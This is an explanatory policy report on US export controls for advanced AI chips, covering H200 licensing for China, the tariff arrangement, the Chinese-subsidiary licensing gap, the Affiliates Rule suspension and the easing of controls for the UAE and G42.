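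Her nomination will lapse if the Senate hasn't acted when this Congress ends. Under Senate rules, unfinished nominations go back to the president, who must resubmit any he still wants confirmed. Committee approval doesn't prevent this. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Confirms Last Trump Modal Administrator; Most Other Nominees Sent Back* reports that two of the transportation nominees the Senate returned around the end of 2025 had already won committee approval. That happened between two sessions of the same Congress, when senators can agree unanimously to keep nominations alive, an option they don't have when a Congress ends.

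Trump could nominate Abby Warren again in January, but she would face a Senate that Democrats will control with 56 seats, Chastain writes. A Democrat will then lead the Banking Committee, and Senator Warren, its senior Democrat, would be in line to become chair. As chair, she could decide whether and when the committee votes on the nominee, and could demand answers about the chip rules first. Until the Senate confirmed someone, the administration could keep using a stand-in.

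## Which AI chips may American firms sell to China?

American firms may sell China AI chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 if BIS grants an export license. Much stronger chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, still face a presumption of denial. This policy prompted Senator Cortez Masto's question to Abby Warren about easing restrictions on semiconductors. By the time she asked, BIS had approved exports of more than 879,000 chips to Chinese companies. Very few had arrived, apparently because the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying them.

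### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the export limits that BIS tightened in October 2023. The company cut the chip's computing power enough that it could sell it in China without a license, but kept the memory fast. Fast memory matters a great deal when a trained model answers users' questions, because the chip then spends much of its time fetching the model's weights.

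In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that H20 exports to China would need a license after all. Nvidia told investors that the government was worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the company said the government had assured it that it would grant the licenses. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. BIS did not publish a rule for any of these decisions.

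The H200 was a much bigger concession, because Nvidia had not weakened it for China. On December 8, 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could ship it to "approved customers" there, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the announcement followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Five weeks later BIS turned the announcement into a regulation.

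### Which chips fall under the January rule

The rule took effect on January 15, 2026. A chip can get case-by-case review only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

Anyone can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet by multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length, since advertised speeds already include the doubling in the TPP formula. Nvidia's headline figures often assume "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and doubles the speed, but TPP under the EAR uses the speed without it. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H200 at 16 bits with sparsity. Without it, the speed is 989.5 trillion, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

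The same calculation for four chips, using the manufacturers' specifications:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the chip entry's thresholds; licensed under the April 2025 order |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
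| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H20 shows how closely a manufacturer can design to a limit. The EAR's chip entry has a second, milder category that starts at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 is 32 points below that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into this category if its performance density is at least 3.2. The H20 is below that threshold too, because its silicon area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of about 2.9.

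In January BIS seems to have chosen which chips to allow and then set the limit to fit them, since its ceiling of 21,000 is just above AMD's MI325X. By the same measure, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, and the B200 is more than twice as powerful as the H200.

### What the exporter and the buyer must promise

Even for chips under the ceilings, the exporter must make a series of certifications, and an application without them goes back to the presumption of denial. An exporter may instead commit to submitting the certification before the chips leave, so BIS can approve a license before it has seen all the supporting evidence.

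Some of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that it won't take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States. The second promise is hard to make with confidence, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 on a production process closely related to the one it uses for Blackwell. A factory line making H200s for China could quite possibly have made better chips for American users.

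A company's exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured in total TPP, may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American users since that chip went on sale. If Americans had bought two million H200s, Nvidia could send up to one million to China. This limit is looser than it sounds because it counts all past American sales rather than sales per year, so it does not slow the pace of exports. It does prevent Nvidia from using the old tactic of building a new chip just under the ceiling and selling it only in China, because a chip with no American sales would have an export limit of zero. The Bureau of Industry and Security also described the policy as covering chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

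Other conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work, and that no party to the deal is on the Entity List. The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and guards the building. If it plans to rent out computing time, the exporter must list the intended customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A cloud company must also agree not to pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone BIS hasn't been told about, unless BIS authorizes it.

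These conditions rely heavily on trust. An American exporter has few ways to check what a Chinese cloud company's customers do with a model, and a Chinese company under pressure from its government has little reason to tell the exporter. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications, but doesn't say how it would do that inside a data center in China.

Finally, an independent American laboratory must test every shipment in the United States. The laboratory may test a sample of the chips if it chooses the sample itself. It can't have a stake in the deal or a Chinese owner, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can disqualify it at any time for any reason. BIS said in its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that the tests would verify a product's "performance and security". The regulation,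 however, requires the laboratory to check only that the chip is no faster than the exporter claimed, which doesn't show who will use it.

BIS estimated that the 100 or so extra applications it expected each year would take 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. That is implausibly low given the list of certifications required.

### How the government gets its 25 percent

Trump had said that a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales would go to the government. The money comes from a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, not from the January rule, which contains no payment clause. Trump signed the proclamation imposing the tariff the day before the rule took effect.

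The import tariff works as a tax on H200 exports to China because the chips must enter the United States first. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but the rule offers case-by-case review only for chips that are tested in the United States and exported from there.

The tariff applies to chips in two narrow bands, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The first, which includes the H200, covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second, which includes the MI325X, covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The H20 and the B200 fall into neither band. Chips for American data centers, research, repairs and several other domestic uses are exempt. But Mayer Brown notes that a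 company that brings chips in either band through the United States to a customer in an allied country has to pay the tariff.

The chips probably pass through America for a legal reason. ECRA forbids charging a fee for considering a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A tariff on imports gets around the wording of both. Trump imposed it under a law on imports that threaten national security, an odd fit for chips that are tested in America and then sent to China.

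### What BIS approved and what arrived

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing figures for AI chip sales to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips there, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The records cover only December 2025 through May 2026.

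AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, lists some of the buyers. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total.

Chris McGuire, the former State Department expert who had criticized the withdrawal of Landon Heid's nomination, called that share "astonishing" and asked whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Commerce replied that its rule adds significant security requirements that applicants must meet to avoid the presumption of denial.

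Both can be right about the facts. The January rule excludes "military end users", which the EAR define by what an organization does. The Pentagon keeps its list under a different law, and being on it doesn't by itself bar a company from getting a license. The Pentagon also added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law. Even so, it is hard to explain why one department treats a company as part of China's military apparatus while another licenses it to buy 150,000 advanced AI chips.

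Some evidence also suggests that officials were in a hurry. Three people with knowledge of the matter said that Under Secretary Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Anonymous accounts deserve caution, but this one matters if true, because the strictness of case-by-case review depends on the people doing it.

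McGuire spoke of chips "shipped" to these companies, but the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Most of the chips seem to have been held up on the Chinese side.

Beijing was reluctant from the start. In January 2026 Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. In May, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip but that Nvidia had delivered none. On July 14, nine days before Abby Warren's hearing, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

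The first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong is the obvious place to put those chips, since it is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under American export rules. A Chinese company that wanted the chips for a data center in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial.

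By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, and that it had stopped shipping them. She didn't say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

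Her figure of $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with the estimated 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong. If an H200 costs around $30,000, that sum would buy about 80,000 of them, which is consistent with several companies getting 10,000 each but far fewer than 600,000. Perhaps Nvidia hadn't yet booked the stored chips as sales, or perhaps the estimate of the stockpile is too high. Either way, Chinese companies could probably use only tens of thousands of H200s under these licenses in November 2026, well under the 879,000 that BIS had approved.

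American controls on the H200 had become loose, but few of the chips were reaching China, mainly because of limits set by Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Beijing could lift those limits at any time. The licenses would then let in a great many chips, unless Nvidia kept up its own halt or BIS revoked the licenses.

BIS does not seem to have changed the January policy since. In November 2026 it issued a long rule on rented computing and on chip sales to several other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no change to the H200 review policy among the rule's main provisions.

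### Does the January rule satisfy the statute?

Abby Warren told Cortez Masto that she would "go back to the statute". Two Democrats had already done so and concluded that the H200 sales Trump had announced were wrong. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Kessler about the sales on December 22, 2025.

*House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025) argues that licensing chips like the H200 for China would be "deeply at odds" with ECRA. The law makes it American policy to restrict items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, and the Justice Department had just described such chips as "integral to modern military applications".

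On December 8, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The timing was awkward for the administration because the Justice Department announced a case that same day about smuggling the chip. The department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

But the quotation is weaker evidence than the letter implies. It comes from a press release in which Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, explained why his case mattered. It isn't a technical finding, and the same release says the chips have both civilian and military uses. The government can also consistently prosecute people for smuggling a product that others may buy with a license, because a license places conditions on the user that a smuggler's customer doesn't accept.

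The first step also has a gap, because ECRA tells officials to restrict such items but doesn't require a ban. China still can't get an H200 without a license, and that requirement is a restriction. A lawyer for Commerce could argue that BIS has restricted the chip by allowing sales to commercial users but not military ones.

That defense depends on whether the commercial users keep to commercial work, which Mast doubts. At a hearing on January 14, he said that private companies in China buy chips for uses that "will ultimately assist militaries of our foreign adversaries", according to Mayer Brown. BIS made much the same point in 2022, when it cited military-civil fusion as a reason for the first chip controls, and the January rule doesn't mention any change in that view. If the bureau still holds that view, a Chinese cloud company's promise that the military won't use its machines shouldn't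 count for much.

BIS did offer a different test in January. It wrote that its conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Under that standard, China can have a lot of chips as long as America has more, and the 50 percent limit on volume follows from it. Senator Warren and Meeks rely instead on a clause about how much the chips would add to China's military. A hundred thousand H200s might help an army design weapons or sort intelligence no matter how many chips America has.

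ECRA's list of aims allows for both tests, but an official who follows the whole statute should also answer the question about military potential. The January notice contains no estimate of how much the H200 would add to Chinese military power or how much American companies would earn, although the law calls for full consideration of the economic impact. BIS may have done this work privately. On the published record, the argument for the rule is thin, and the Democrats have the stronger case about the reasons for it, even if they would probably lose a dispute about its legality.

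The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the law under which courts usually review agencies' decisions, so a challenger would have trouble getting a hearing. In practice, the officials who apply the statute, who would include Abby Warren, also decide what it requires.

### Bills to give Congress a say

ECRA already requires Commerce to give licensing records to the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee on request. Mast used the committee's powers under the same law to release his figures, but they came out almost six months after the last approvals they cover, too late to stop any of them.

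Mast's AI Overwatch Act, introduced on December 19, 2025, would change this by treating AI chips somewhat like missiles. Commerce would have to notify Congress 30 days before licensing advanced AI chips for China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and lawmakers could use that time to pass a resolution blocking the sale. The draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

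The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill had clear support from both parties but not from the White House. The committee vote is its last known step.

Even if the bill became law, the president could veto any resolution blocking a sale. In 2019, Trump vetoed resolutions Congress had passed to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The 30-day wait might do more good than the power to block, because Nvidia and Commerce would have to defend each large sale in public before it happened. BIS would have had to explain 150,000 chips for Tencent while its explanation could still affect the outcome.

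Other bills take different routes:

- The SAFE Chips Act, from early December 2025, would have Commerce refuse licenses for chips above the level then allowed for China. It would tie officials' hands in advance, so Congress wouldn't need to fight over each sale.
- The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer their products to American businesses before selling them to China. BIS put a version of this idea into the January rule, with its promises about American orders, but an exporter's certification is easier to satisfy than a legal right for the American buyer.
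- The China AI Power Report Act would require annual reports from Commerce on China's AI capabilities. The committee approved a bill for a report of this kind by 47 votes to 0.

Any of these bills that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

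## Could Chinese-owned firms abroad buy chips without a license?

Officially, a company with a Chinese parent has needed an export license for advanced AI chips since November 2023, wherever it operates. But between May 2025 and May 2026, many exporters couldn't tell whether this rule still applied, and Southeast Asian subsidiaries of Chinese companies probably bought large numbers of Nvidia's best chips. When Senator Reed asked about these purchases, Abby Warren told him she knew of no loophole.

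### How the requirement got lost

BIS's first chip controls, in 2022, mainly targeted shipments to China. Chinese buyers got around them through subsidiaries in other countries, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China. In response, BIS began requiring a license on November 17, 2023, to send advanced AI chips to any firm with its headquarters or "ultimate parent company" in Country Group D:5 or Macau, even if the firm was in Malaysia or Singapore. This requirement, in section 744.23 of the EAR, covered both the strongest AI chips and the less powerful category.

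Fourteen months later, the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers, as Asia Times describes, and required a license for the most powerful chips everywhere outside the United States. A separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers of those chips must have seemed redundant. BIS moved the most powerful chips from section 744.23 to the worldwide requirement in section 742.6 but left less powerful chips under section 744.23, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

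Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation", and the tiers would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it later. The formal rescission took 18 months.

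In the meantime, BIS still enforced the rule that included the license requirement for weaker chips, but had said it would not enforce the one that covered the strongest chips. An exporter could therefore be less certain of needing a license to sell a Blackwell to a Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia than to sell the same firm a weaker chip.

### An order from Malaysia

Suppose that in February 2026 the Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen internet company orders 100 Blackwell servers, each with eight B200 chips, from an American server maker. A license application to ship the servers to Shenzhen would face a presumption of denial. The seller's lawyer has to work out whether the Malaysian address makes a difference.

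The lawyer could argue that the seller may ship. Before the Diffusion Rule, Malaysia was not among the destinations for which these chips required a license. The text of the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned buyers no longer includes the strongest chips. That leaves only the worldwide requirement, which BIS has promised not to enforce.

The opposite argument is that Chinese-owned firms abroad still needed a license, because that requirement was more than a year older than the Diffusion Rule. BIS objected to the burdens the rule added in 2025, but the rule had only moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. On this view, BIS had stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement for sales to a Malaysian bank, for example, but still enforced it for sales to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary.

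The May 2025 announcement gives some support to both arguments. Under Secretary Kessler told his officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule and made no exception for its older parts. But he also promised to keep American technology "out of the hands of our adversaries", so he probably didn't intend to let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips. The second argument is stronger, but the first had some basis, and a seller with a large order had a strong incentive to prefer it.

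Even the first argument doesn't make the sale legal, because the Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations and its worldwide license requirement was still the law. BIS had only promised not to punish anyone for breaking it. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that this non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion while it prepared to formally rescind the Diffusion Rule. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) expected the decision to have little practical effect, because GAO can't force BIS to enforce anything, but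 thought it had added to the confusion.

Nvidia seems to have known that it needed a license. A company official told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that Nvidia could not ship these chips to Chinese-owned subsidiaries because Commerce had imposed a license requirement on it by letter. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and many of Nvidia's chips reach customers inside servers that other companies build and sell. If the server maker in the example had no letter of its own, it had to rely on the regulations and the press release. The letter supports BIS's position that it never meant to exempt these sales from licensing, but it also means that BIS privately told Nvidia about a requirement that it left other companies to work out for themselves.

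### The guidance of May 31

At the end of May 2026, an unsigned paper about the loophole circulated in Washington. It was dated Friday, May 29, and included the line "the floodgates have quietly opened". BIS replied that Sunday in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS wrote that exporters had asked whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for the strongest chips, and that "The answer is yes." The non-enforcement policy applied only to buyers with no headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

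Some exporters were apparently still unsure whether this covered whole servers or only the chips. On June 17, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that it covered any advanced computing item containing such a chip.

The Malaysian subsidiary's next order would therefore need a license, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial. The EAR also normally forbid anyone to use or service an item they know was exported illegally, so an engineer who repaired one of the 100 servers the subsidiary already had could have broken the law. But BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of their chips "until further notice from BIS", as long as they otherwise followed the rules.

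BIS did not define "bona fide operator," as Baker McKenzie points out. The term might include the Chinese-owned subsidiary itself, or only an independent company that houses the subsidiary's servers.

BIS gave American sellers no such allowance and instead referred them to its procedure for reporting their own violations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* suggests this may be a sign of closer enforcement to come. If BIS treats the subsidiary as a bona fide operator, the company the controls are meant to stop keeps its servers, while the American seller risks a penalty.

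Without the allowance, a sudden ban on servicing would have hit data centers in friendly countries, including some that bought in good faith. But AI servers stay useful for years, so the allowance also leaves most of the damage in place. Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that favors tighter controls, argued that Commerce should start taking away Chinese firms' access to the chips (*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China*, FDD, 2026).

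### Was there a gap?

A BIS spokesperson told Freifeld and Potkin that the guidance clarified "export license requirements that have been in place since 2023". Commerce did not admit a failure, although that headline suggests it did. Abby Warren's answer to Reed seven weeks later was consistent with the spokesperson's statement.

Some other administration officials worried that Chinese companies had bought Blackwell servers through their subsidiaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials spent the week after the guidance arguing over whether their policy had opened a gap. Chris McGuire, the former State Department expert, was sure it had. He blamed BIS for announcing that it would stop enforcing certain regulations without making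 clear which ones, and wrote that Chinese companies could buy Blackwell chips "all legally and without a license".

McGuire's "legally" goes too far, because a license requirement existed throughout. But McGuire is right about the cause. BIS wrote in its guidance that exporters had been asking about the requirement, and they would have had little reason to ask if the May 2025 announcement had been clear. BIS could have answered them with the same page and a half at any time in the following year, but it did so only when the unsigned paper reached Washington.

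If BIS now pursues companies that sold chips without a license, they will reply that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule containing the license requirement, and a court might well sympathize.

### Who bought the chips, and how many

Nobody has published a count. The most common figure, "hundreds of thousands", comes from one unnamed person in the chip industry who, according to Freifeld and Potkin, has deep knowledge of the supply chain. McGuire wrote that Chinese companies had bought the chips "very likely at scale", but gave no number.

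If the estimate is roughly right, the loophole mattered more than licensed sales to China. If subsidiaries bought 200,000 B200 chips, each with a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000, the chips would have a combined TPP of 7.2 billion, equal to about 455,000 H200s. By comparison, Chinese companies could probably use tens of thousands of H200s under license.

The supporting evidence is circumstantial. FDD points out that orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate, surged during the year. But the region was having a data center boom anyway, and Chinese companies could rent computing time there without owning any chips, so the surge doesn't show who the buyers were. Burnham also wrote that firms in China's military industry had clearly gained computing power this way. His evidence is about the Chinese military's attempts to buy Nvidia chips, and none of it traces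 chips to a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore.

Reports also name few buyers. The Next Web mentions Alibaba only as an example of a company that could have used the loophole. Asia Times reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming firm, bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. That case began before the guidance, though, and the American investigation concerns whether Megaspeed helped other Chinese companies evade the controls.

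### Senator Warren's demand for records

BIS may have records showing whether it had told exporters all along that the requirement survived, as its spokesperson implied, or had given different companies different answers. In the letter that Senator Warren released on the day of Abby Warren's hearing, the senator asked Kessler for every letter, legal opinion or other written message since May 13, 2025, in which BIS had told a company whether it needed a license to sell advanced AI chips to firms with Chinese parents.

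Most of the senator's letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) was about the loophole that worried her most, involving foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. She acknowledged that the May 31 guidance had "closed a different loophole." Huawei had used a front company to order what may have been millions of chips from TSMC. In January 2025, BIS responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires a foundry to presume that an advanced chip needs a license unless the foundry or its customer passes certain checks.

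The foundry rule relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, so once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, a foundry could argue that it was free to ship chips to an unknown customer in, say, Singapore without the checks. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, made the same complaint in August. He thanked Kessler for the May guidance, which he called "a critical step", but asked BIS to make clear that the foundry rule was still in effect. His agreement with Senator Warren makes the concern harder to dismiss as partisan.

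Senator Warren had also noticed that BIS first posted its June 17 answers under a file name beginning with "fdd", the initials of the foundry rule, and later renamed the file. The answers did not mention foundries. She asked for all the drafts, presumably because she suspected that BIS had written something about foundries and then removed it.

The senator cited her right under ECRA to the bureau's records and set a deadline of August 7. No reply from BIS is publicly known. On July 30, she wrote to Kessler again, and also to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. She said that the bureau's activities "appear to have ground to a halt" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration*, 2026).

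The argument over ownership has since become much less important for Malaysia. On November 19, 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule and began requiring a license for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt. The server maker in the example would now need a license even if its customer were wholly Malaysian.

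### The Affiliates Rule

Exporters can still struggle to tell whether a buyer counts as Chinese. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS has not settled whether a firm can have more than one "ultimate parent company", and BIS's May guidance used the phrase once in the plural. The license requirement therefore may or may not cover a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Malaysian company.

The Affiliates Rule has a clearer test, but for a different purpose. The Entity List used to restrict only the organizations it named, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary with another name. Under the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, a firm automatically falls under Entity List restrictions if listed companies own at least half of it. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the shares of listed owners count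 together, so a firm is restricted if one owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent.

Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company, the holding company is restricted. If the holding company owns half of a factory, the factory is restricted too, although the listed company's indirect share of it is only 25 percent.

The headquarters requirement applies to every Chinese company but only to advanced chips. The Affiliates Rule applies only to firms that listed companies own, but it can cover ordinary goods such as spare parts. Suspending the Affiliates Rule therefore let listed companies' subsidiaries buy many less sensitive American products that their owners could not, but it did not reopen the loophole for Blackwell servers.

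BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, six weeks after it came out, as part of a trade truce with Beijing. China suspended its own measures, including a near-total ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need for chips and weapons. BIS estimated that the suspension would save exporters 245 license applications. That is a small number for such a disputed rule, but it leaves out sales that companies would have abandoned rather than apply for a license.

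The Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically on November 10, 2026. On November 5, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which delayed its return until January 10, 2027. Kessler signed the extension, and the contact for questions was Noah Jaffe, who has been temporarily filling the post that Abby Warren seeks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the extension as part of the truce.

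Beijing followed within days. On November 9 it gave 16 American organizations another two months' relief from a ban on buying Chinese dual-use goods, although sellers must still apply for licenses, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Beijing also extended its suspension of some tariffs and port fees after a video call between the two governments on November 6, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). A further extension will keep the ban on gallium and the other metals suspended until January 27, 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

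BIS did not claim in either notice that the listed companies' subsidiaries had become less dangerous. ECRA allows controls to serve foreign policy, so the government may trade one away for metals that American industry needs, and the trade may have been a good one. But it is hard to call a control effective when its targets can wait for the next round of talks or restructure their ownership in the meantime. Abby Warren's office would be responsible for the Affiliates Rule if the Senate confirmed her, but the trade negotiators will probably decide whether the rule returns in January.

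## Could chips sold to the United Arab Emirates reach China?

AI chips sold to the United Arab Emirates could reach China if someone in the Emirates resold them. Chinese companies could also rent computing time on the chips without moving them. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a case of either. But a July 2026 decision let G42, the Emirates' main AI company, buy advanced chips without the export licenses that BIS had been using to impose security conditions. Senator Van Hollen asked Abby Warren about that decision.

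### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In late 2023, the Biden administration effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from the Emirates and Saudi Arabia because both countries had close technology ties with Chinese firms, according to *Trump’s AI thaw*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

Trump changed course on a visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The American and Emirati governments agreed on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal, then under negotiation, would let the Emirates import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. G42 would get 100,000, and the rest would go to American companies building data centers there.

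The White House said the Emirates had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion and ensure controlled access to technology", according to The Cipher Brief. Some American officials still feared that China would gain access to the chips, and their concerns were holding up the exports, Middle East Eye reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The first licenses, in October 2025, covered only American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

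In November, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, from Nvidia's Blackwell line. That was about a third of G42's planned share for one year. Humain, a Saudi company, could buy the same amount. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS said it would monitor their compliance, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

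Only a first batch of chips had reached G42 by August 2026, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). As of late October, the first 200 megawatts of the campus were due to start operating by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

### What BIS changed in July

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its export controls for the United Arab Emirates in a final rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, without prior public comment. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the country's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The rule moved the Emirates from two country groups for chemical, biological and missile risks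 to Country Group A:5, alongside allies such as Britain and Australia.

The new status doesn't let everyone in the Emirates buy AI chips freely. As the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains, BIS limited license-free access to approved recipients. The text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), sorts buyers as follows:

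| Buyer in the Emirates | AI chips without a license? | Certain military and other sensitive goods without a license? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No, but BIS intends to review applications "favorably" | No | None stated |
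| Other companies | No | No | Not applicable |

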